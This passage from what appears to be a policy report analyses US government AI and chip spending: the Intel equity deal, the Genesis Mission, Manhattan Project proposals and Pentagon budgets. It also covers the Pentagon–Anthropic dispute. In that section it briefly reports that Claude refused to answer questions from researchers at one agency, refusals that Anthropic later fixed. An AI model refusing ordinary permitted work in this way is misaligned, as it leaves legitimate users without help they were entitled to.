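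Intel's lawyers say that the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. That account and the unsealed papers can both be true, because a company can bargain over details after learning that the main demand is fixed. Lutnick, however, said that Tan had told him before the White House meeting that he didn't want the grants, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Neither man explained why. Even if Tan did say so, it wouldn't show that he wanted to exchange the grants for a tenth of the company.

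Paisner argues that no law lets the Commerce Department acquire stock in a listed company in this way, and he wants the court to cancel the shares. The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, but the government points to wording in the act that allows the department to enter into such transactions "as may be necessary". In its announcement, Intel warned investors that a court or Congress could later find the deal unauthorised. The case moved from a Delaware state court to the federal court there in April 2026, and a judge has scheduled a hearing for 10 December.

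The government can influence chip companies without owning shares in them. The Commerce Department put pressure on Intel by withholding money before the government owned any part of the company. At Nvidia, senior officials gave the board their views on Jensen Huang before it reinstated him as chief executive in November 2026, and Trump said he had persuaded the directors. Nvidia had also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from one AI chip sold in China, and later 25% from a more powerful one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. A count of subsidies would miss these payments because the money goes to the state.

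### Did the deal add any state money?

The deal required no new vote in Congress and involved no new money. The government had already awarded the $8.9 billion to Intel, and the $11.1 billion "total investment" in Intel's announcement included $2.2 billion that the company had received earlier, for which the government got no shares.

The deal may still have increased the amount Intel receives. In July 2025, a month before the deal, Tan announced that Intel would slow construction in Ohio to match demand. Slower construction would mean meeting fewer milestones, so Intel might never have earned the full grant. The deal made the whole $5.7 billion certain and brought it forward. If Intel would otherwise have received the money two years later on average, and it borrowed at 6%, early payment would be worth about $0.6 billion to it.

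The deal did not change how much cash Intel was due, but it required Intel to give the government shares, which reduced its subsidy. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, while the government credited Intel with $20.47 each. A share purchase below the market price has a negative grant equivalent, before counting the value of the early payment and the cancelled obligations.

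Paisner goes further and argues that Intel received nothing meaningful in return, because the government only promised to pay what it already owed. The argument is convincing for the $850 million that Intel had earned but not been paid, but weaker for the rest of the factory grant, which depended on future construction.

Converting the grant to equity also loosened the link between the money and American factories. The agreement releases Intel from its obligations under the 2024 grant contract as far as the law allows, except for Secure Enclave, so Intel can now use the $5.7 billion much like any other cash. In April 2026 it paid $14.2 billion to buy back a 49% interest in its Irish factory from the investment firm Apollo. The purchase shows that a government has less say over where a company invests when its funding isn't tied to milestones, though it doesn't mean that CHIPS money went to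 Ireland.

### Whether a higher share price counts as spending

The government's stake has gained a lot of value. TechSpot valued it at close to $25 billion at the closing price of $57.40 on 27 November 2026. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column that strongly criticises the deal, valued it at $27.1 billion on 1 December, when the share price was $62.54. At its peak on 30 June, the stake had been worth $61.7 billion.

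All three valuations count the full 433 million shares, including those still in escrow. The government had received only about 303 million by late September, worth $18.9 billion at the December price. It will get half of the escrowed shares in any case, which brings the figure to about $23 billion. The other half depends on work that Intel hasn't yet done.

None of this gain is spending on AI or on chips. When Intel's share price rises, the government's stake is worth more, but Intel receives no additional money. Counting the gain would also make the size of the programme depend on the stock market. Between June and December, the programme would have shrunk by more than $34 billion without any change in policy. Similarly, the government lost roughly $10 billion on the General Motors shares it bought when the carmaker was close to bankruptcy, and that loss was a cost to taxpayers but not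 an additional effort to build cars. If the government sells its Intel shares, the proceeds will reduce the programme's final cost, which is a reason to report gains and losses separately from what the state puts in.

Intel recorded a loss of $12.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 because the shares in escrow, which it must release at a price fixed in 2025, had become much more valuable. The loss involved no cash payment but reflects a transfer of value from Intel's other shareholders to the state. It is larger than everything the government has paid the company.

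### Later share deals

The Commerce Department has since made smaller deals to exchange other chip subsidies for shares. In December 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement to provide up to $150 million to xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the machines that print chips, in return for a stake. Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel when it won its grants, is xLight's executive chairman. Deals in July 2026 to exchange grants for shares totaled $874 million, about a tenth of the Intel purchase.

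xLight differs from Intel in one important way. It had no earlier grant contract for the government to reopen, so it could compare the offer with other sources of capital and decline. The deal looks like an ordinary investment by a state fund, whereas Intel gave up shares for money it had already won. In both cases the department was using funds that Congress had voted in 2022, and such deals can continue only until those funds run out or Congress votes more.

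### How much of this supports AI chips

None of the factory money is reserved for AI. Estimating the part that supports AI chips means looking at what the subsidised factories produce.

Intel's data-centre and AI division brought in 41% of the revenue of its products business in the second quarter of 2026, and the division's sales were 59% higher than a year earlier. That 41% is a generous estimate of AI's share, because the division mainly sells general-purpose server processors, many of which do work unrelated to AI. Intel's foundry division, which runs its factories, earned only $174 million of its $5.4 billion in revenue from outside customers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Intel (2026). The companies that design the leading AI chips therefore get little from Intel's factories so far.

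There is a much stronger case for counting the subsidy to TSMC's Arizona site as AI spending. The site has been producing wafers for Nvidia's AI chips since October 2025, although it also makes chips for phones and other products. Micron makes memory, which AI servers use in large quantities, but laptops use it too.

These facts allow only a rough range for the AI share of the $13.1 billion paid by August 2026. A generous estimate counts 41% of Intel's $7.9 billion and half of the other companies' $5.2 billion, which gives $5.8 billion, or 44%. A strict estimate counts nothing for Intel and a quarter for the others, which gives $1.3 billion, or 10%. Because the fractions for the other companies are guesses, the summary row below gives the full chip total without separating out an AI share.

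### The chip programme in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $53 billion, plus the tax credit | $36.2 billion (January 2025) | $13.1 billion (August 2026) | $7.5 billion | 0.025% |

The "legally committed" column is the sum of $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans at face value. Neither it nor the "paid out" column includes the tax credit.

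The annual average counts the same grants, minus the $5.7 billion that became a share purchase, for a total of $25 billion. It also counts the loans as about $0.7 billion, using the 12% grant equivalent from the European Commission's example as a rough substitute for their real terms. Together these come to $5.1 billion a year over the five budget years from 2022 to 2026. The remaining $2.4 billion a year is one tenth of CBO's original ten-year estimate for the credit. The average excludes the Intel stake, which has a purchase price of $8.9 billion. The government had paid about $6.3 billion of that by late September 2026.

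The tax credit is the most uncertain part of this estimate. If it cost three times CBO's estimate, the average annual cost would rise to $12.3 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Counting the Intel money as a grant would add only $1.1 billion a year. Cash payments probably peaked in 2025, when Intel received $5.7 billion, about 0.02% of GDP, on 27 August alone.

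## The Genesis Mission and the calls for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A national mission of that kind has one goal, one body responsible for reaching it and its own budget. The Manhattan Project's goal was to build an atomic bomb. The US Army ran it, and Congress funded it without most members knowing what the money was for. Apollo's goal was to land people on the Moon, and NASA ran it from its own budget.

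A year before Trump's order, a congressional commission had asked for something closer to this definition.

### The commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Its November 2024 annual report recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or beats people at every cognitive task. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the power and money to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

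The commission had a single goal, but it did not name an agency to run the project or specify a budget. Epoch, which is outside government, later estimated that an Apollo-sized budget could pay for a training run thousands of times larger than GPT-4's.

Supporters of the project broadly argue that AGI would shift the balance of power between states, that China is racing to build it, that American companies won't build it first without the state's help, and that a state project would secure the lead. Critics have disputed all of these claims except the first.

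There is little dispute that AI could shift the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters at the time that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can do so. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are, if anything, more alarmed than the commission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the best-known critique of a state AGI project, they argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival.

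Helberg also said that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had published almost no evidence for this. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman add that the claim could be self-fulfilling. If both governments would prefer that nobody raced, but each will race if it expects the other to, a highly publicized American project gives Beijing a reason to start racing.

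The claim that companies need the state's money has held up worst, given how much they now spend on computing clusters. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues that the Energy Department may do better as a coordinator than as a competitor, because industry spends so much more on compute than the government can. Helberg himself named energy as a bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data centres. Companies can't easily pool their chips, however, and the commission's contracts with separate companies wouldn't achieve that either.

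### Would rivals let it finish?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly object to the idea that a state project would secure the lead. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may gain power over them or lose control of the system, which could harm everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project early, and they can escalate from spying to cyberattacks that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centres. The government couldn't hide a project on this scale because satellites could see its buildings and power plants. The three call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

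Rivals could also match the project. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

One weakness in the sabotage argument is that a rival may not know when to strike, because satellites can show how many buildings a project has but not how good its algorithms are. A company on the verge of superintelligence would also be as threatening as a government, so the argument counts more against any open race for dominance, including a private one, than against state ownership as such. Still, a declared national race leaves less doubt about its purpose than a commercial data centre does, which seems enough to make the commission's public, explicitly competitive version the riskiest one.

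### What Trump's order set up

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), never mentions AGI. Trump writes that America is in a race for dominance in AI, but the mission he orders is to speed up the use of AI for scientific discovery. Officials usually state the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The Energy Department has since used language closer to the commission's. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the work as "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, but the projects are ordinary applied research. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists, among others, a tool for designing microchips that survive extreme cold and an automated assistant for tuning a machine that separates rare isotopes.

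The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". Researchers train models on the federal government's scientific data, using supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The models and AI agents suggest, for example, a new material. Robotic laboratories make and test it, and the results go back into the models, closing the loop. Trump gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge.

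A race to AGI would need a different system from the Genesis Mission's. The Department of Energy had the world's three fastest supercomputers in November 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). But Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has complained of a gap in the government's capacity for AI supercomputing, Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

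The mission best meets the definition's requirement for a responsible body. The energy secretary builds and runs the platform, and Gil is in charge day to day. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the mission across the government, but he can only coordinate the other agencies, which keep their own budgets and priorities.

The Genesis Mission does worst on having a single goal. The Department of Energy began with 26 challenges, including fusion power, water forecasting and digitising old nuclear records. The Institute for Progress pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and urged the department to choose a handful. The list had grown to 33 by July 2026, according to UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing that a lobbyist wrote for a network of universities and companies.

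The order also provided no money. Trump made its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so funding had to come from existing agency budgets or a later vote in Congress.

Kratsios has also compared the mission to the years after 1945, when Roosevelt's adviser Vannevar Bush called for a broad expansion of public science. Bush's plan was nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project, because it meant supporting many fields with no single target. The comparison fits the mission's long list of challenges better, but it doesn't fit the budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios also told Congress that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027.

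### The money, announcement by announcement

The Energy Department announced the first awards in December 2025. They totaled $320 million for AI in science, most of it for the department's own national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne near Chicago, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The money went to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories for the platform.

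In March 2026 the department invited teams from laboratories, universities and companies to compete for $293 million. Gil said the call drew two and a half times as much interest as the department's next largest, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). On 22 July the department named 278 winning projects. One, on nuclear energy, will get $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. Most of the others are small grants that last nine months.

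On the same day, the White House announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments from more than 15 agencies. The announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), gives neither the period the commitments cover nor a breakdown of the total. Kratsios placed the mission in a tradition of "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions".

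The agencies' own statements give part of the breakdown. *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) published its own list, as did the Department of the Interior in *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026). The other figures come from *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

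| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | over $1.5 billion | over $200 million in fiscal 2026, over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 |
| NIH | over $1.2 billion | fiscal 2026 (obligated) and 2027 (planned) |
| NSF | up to about $580 million | $400 million over four years, the rest undated |
| Energy Department | over $250 million | nine months to three years |
| Interior Department | about $110 million | fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
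| NASA | over $100 million | "the next few years" |
| Total | about $3.7 billion | |

These sums account for about three quarters of the headline figure, and the White House has not published where the rest comes from. The spending period varies by agency. It starts in fiscal 2025, which ended eight weeks before Trump signed the order, and runs to about 2030 for NSF's network of automated laboratories. Most of the money falls in fiscal 2026 and 2027. At least $1.3 billion of it, the Pentagon's share for 2027, was planned before Congress had passed that year's budget.

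On 8 October 2026 the Energy Department added $159 million for 12 larger three-year projects. That brought its awards under the competition to $434 million across 297 grants, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a Science News report. Including the December awards, the total is about $754 million.

Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing the same day. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and six others smaller sums. The pledges are private money and come largely as products. Giving away cloud credits with a list price of $1 million costs a company less than $1 million. In July the department had already counted more than $800 million from partners, but the two figures probably overlap, because Gil put the total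 for industry at $2.5 billion in November.

Under the commission's plan, the government would have paid AI companies to build AGI, whereas in the Genesis Mission AI companies are donating computing power to the government's scientists. Their pledges total $2.4 billion, which the biggest technology companies spend on computing clusters in less than a day and a half.

There is also a $1 billion partnership with Japan, which GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) dates to June 2026. The totals here exclude this sum because it is unclear how the two governments split the cost.

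### What Congress was willing to vote

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department. The office would have supported the mission and built AI supercomputers. But the administration proposed to take the money from the department's Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen by $1.11 billion. The total request for all the offices under Gil was only $116 million higher than the year before, about a tenth of the $1.2 billion. Biological and environmental research would have had the largest proportional cut, of more than half.

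Both chambers rejected the new office. The House bill gave it no money and instead raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in 2026, with a small increase for supercomputing. The House was willing to spend more on science, but through programmes it already controlled.

The Senate's draft, released in November 2026, caps spending on mission-related work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The cap doesn't necessarily give those offices new money. Even if the full amount were new, it would be 39% of what the administration wanted.

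Neither version was law by 23 November, when FedScoop published *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department was operating under a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December 2026. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He had said in June that he wanted more appropriations and a bipartisan law to establish the mission permanently. Without that law, a later president could end the mission by signing an order.

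As part of the mission, the department announced a fellowship worth up to $100 million for about 100 doctoral students, but only $20 million of that is for fiscal 2027. The rest depends on future votes in Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026).

### New money, or old money with a new name?

Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has a fair case for fiscal 2026, when Congress largely reversed the science cuts Trump had proposed and gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion, $10 million more than in 2025. The 26 original challenges also came largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories, so much of the mission may be existing research under a new name.

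However, if the laboratories were already doing the work, the mission adds little to what the government spends on AI. If they weren't, other research must have lost funding, because a budget that grew by $10 million can't cover hundreds of millions in new awards. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money comes from the department's regular appropriations or from funds that the laboratories set aside for their own research.

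The exception is the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Congress passed it several months before Trump signed the order, so the law provided new money for AI but, strictly, not for the mission. That money could cover at most $265 million of the $754 million in awards. The other $489 million or more has to come out of ordinary budgets, some of it in later years.

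Gil's position is much weaker for fiscal 2027, because the administration asked Congress in writing to move $1.2 billion out of the Office of Science. Congress refused, which is a reason to doubt that large-scale diversion has happened there, but not a reason to doubt that officials wanted it.

The other agencies' contributions look more like relabelling. NIH counts more than $1.2 billion of funding as "aligned" with the mission's challenges, but it had already obligated much of that money when it joined. NSF has asked researchers to fit their proposals to the mission's goals within existing programmes. Its planned budget for 2027 is $4.0 billion, down from $8.8 billion, so AI could receive a larger share of a much smaller total. The Pentagon is the most likely source of new money because it plans $1.3 billion for 2027, more than six times the 2026 figure, but nobody outside the department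 can yet tell how much of that replaces older AI research.

There is also some evidence of outright diversion. At a hearing in July, members of Congress cited a report in Nature that the government was redirecting about $1.5 billion of NSF funds to White House initiatives such as the Genesis Mission. Kratsios told them to ask NSF. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that the federal programme behind his grant was ending. He then won funding from the mission with a proposal built on the AI tools his laboratory was already developing. His case can't settle where the $5 billion came from, but it shows why diversion is hard to prove or refute, since his laboratory kept receiving federal money but for a different purpose.

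### The Genesis Mission in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion (July 2026) | $754 million in awards (October 2026) | Not published | $2.5 billion | 0.008% |

The annual average is a high estimate. It assigns the whole headline figure to fiscal 2026 and 2027, though some of the money is older and some will arrive later. It also counts the full amount as AI spending, though the Interior Department's part includes water and mineral data. It excludes the companies' pledges. The awards alone, spread over the same two years, would come to $377 million a year, or about 0.001% of GDP. The new money Congress has approved for AI science since 2025 is smaller still, at $265 million in total.

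At its peak, the Manhattan Project's share of GDP was about fifty times that of the generous figure. The commission's project would have needed a vote of Congress, and Congress has not held one.

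## US military AI budgets and the power to compel companies

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request contains the largest sums the Trump administration has asked Congress to spend on AI. They are many times the size of the Genesis Mission, and Congress hasn't approved them. The administration has also tried to force an AI company to change its terms, first with a threat and then with a ban, neither of which required a vote in Congress.

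### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It sought $350 billion of this through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. That $350 billion includes nearly all the money for AI and drones. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

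The drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests uncrewed systems and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, of which only $1 billion is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

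That is an increase of more than 24,000%, but much of it comes from moving existing programmes under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). On that basis the request quadrupled. For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI, a category that covered a different set of programmes.

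The DAWG money isn't mainly for research, but officials labeled it research and development because that label lets them buy small batches of equipment and change the design as they go. The budget doesn't separate the software that steers a drone from the drone itself, so the share of the $54.6 billion that pays for AI is unknown.

| Purpose | Request for fiscal 2027 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
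| Drones and other autonomous systems | $54.6 billion | 53% |
| Government-owned AI computing | $46 billion | 45% |
| Licences for Maven, Palantir's military AI software | over $1.5 billion | about 1% |
| Total | about $102 billion | |

The Maven figure comes from PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The table leaves out counter-drone weapons and munitions.

The $46 billion matters most for takeoff because it would buy compute. According to FedScoop, $29.5 billion would go to an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another budget line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. Both lines may be part of the $46 billion, so adding them to it could double-count the money.

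If the Pentagon spent $46 billion in one year, that would be about 0.15% of US GDP, more than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share. It would be about 7% of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. But the Pentagon could spread reconciliation money over several years, which would lower the annual share. The request does not describe a plan to train a frontier model, and FedScoop reports that the Pentagon is trying to fit commercial AI models into its operations.

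### What Congress has voted

Republicans in Congress passed roughly $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in the fiscal 2026 budget cycle, but the money covers far more than AI. The clearest figure for money received for 2026 is the DAWG's $225.9 million. It is less clear how much of the $13.4 billion request Congress granted.

Both chambers have resisted the administration's reliance on reconciliation for 2027, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, but it includes only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 8% of the $75 billion the Pentagon wanted. The DAWG would get an additional $3 billion. MeriTalk lists missile defence, munitions and autonomous systems among the items the committee moved,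 but not AI infrastructure.

In early December the reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). For now, the same stopgap law funds the Pentagon and the Energy Department, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

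The Pentagon's direct contracts with frontier AI developers are much smaller than these requests. Anthropic signed one worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), a news summary that gives the wrong year for the company's later dispute with the Pentagon. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The four contracts total at most $800 million, about 0.8% of the 2027 request for drones, computing and Maven.

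### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. In 1953 it let four of the act's original seven parts expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those parts had allowed the president to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. If a national AI project requisitioned electricity, as Berg and Ho suggest it could, it would therefore have to rely on another law or on the act's remaining power to allocate supplies.

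Three parts survive:

- **Priorities and allocation (Title I).** The president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others, and can direct how scarce materials, services and facilities are used.
- **Financial support (Title III).** The government can make loans, guarantee them, buy goods or promise to buy them, in order to expand an industry that defence needs.
- **General provisions (Title VII).** These include the power to collect information from companies.

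The best-known use of the Defense Production Act in AI was the Biden administration's rule that developers report their safety tests to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The rule required companies only to share information, and Trump revoked the order behind it when he returned to office.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act freely outside AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses for the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and minerals. In 2026 Trump also invoked the act for weapons supplies (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026) and oil (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). No administration has announced an order under the act to send chips to an AI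 project or pool companies' compute.

Congress also has to renew the act regularly. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and during a lapse agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. Trump's oil order came three weeks later, so Congress has presumably extended it again.

Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents now use the act as a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defence. If he is right, a president could easily declare AI essential to defence. Using the act to change what an AI company sells would be harder, though the government came close to trying it in February 2026.

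### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop those limits, and the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Al Jazeera and Reuters.

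The Pentagon did not carry out the threat. The act might not have worked, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms, and the government could have replied that national defence overrides them. No court has settled the question for an AI model.

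On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of invoking the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon had threatened. He did so under two procurement laws, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. The two measures have nearly opposite effects, since the Act forces a company to supply something the country can't do without, while a supply chain ban stops it from supplying. Claude is unlikely to have been both indispensable and too dangerous to use, which suggests that the aim in both cases was to make Anthropic give way.

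Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and won only one case:

| Law | Whose actions create the risk | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | An "adversary" | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Designation unlawful, permanently blocked |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | "Any person" | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

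The California judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Washington court, applying the broader law, found no retaliation and held that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

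The evidence in the Washington case was fairly weak. The government pointed out that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two judges in the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

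That reasoning would cover almost any AI developer. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

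*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA order stands for now, but contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Anthropic estimates that it missed out on billions of dollars in business, but it could still afford to refuse. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract. The government has much less leverage over a company that can raise that much from investors than it had over Intel, which was waiting for its government grants.

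### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after the Washington court's ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It commits no public money.

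Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The new term is therefore not evidence of a project to build superintelligence.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others:

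- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

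The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures and how they could respond better, including with their existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The announcement gave it no budget or new legal powers, and it will not run a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its members can still act through their own agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

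### Has control moved faster than money?

The government's attempts to control companies have moved faster than its budget requests. The Pentagon went from a demand to a ban within weeks, but in December Congress had still not voted on the budget request the Pentagon published in April. The Commerce Department agreed with Intel to take a tenth of the company less than two weeks after Trump first asked for it. Officials could make the ban and the Intel deal under existing laws, whereas new money needs a new vote in Congress.

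Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon cut itself off from a model it had already used in classified systems. No company has had to hand over compute or merge with a rival, as companies do in some takeoff scenarios. The government has shown that it can punish a frontier developer that wants its business, but that is a weaker power than being able to direct one.

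Funding has also grown slowly more because of Congress than because of the administration, which requested $46 billion for AI computing in a single budget. If the reconciliation bill had passed, government funding would have grown about as fast as government control, and the sums would have been far larger than anything else in the federal AI budget.

### The military budget in one row

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
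|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $102 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | $226 million (DAWG, fiscal 2026) | Not published | $0.2 billion to $13.4 billion | 0.001% to 0.04% |

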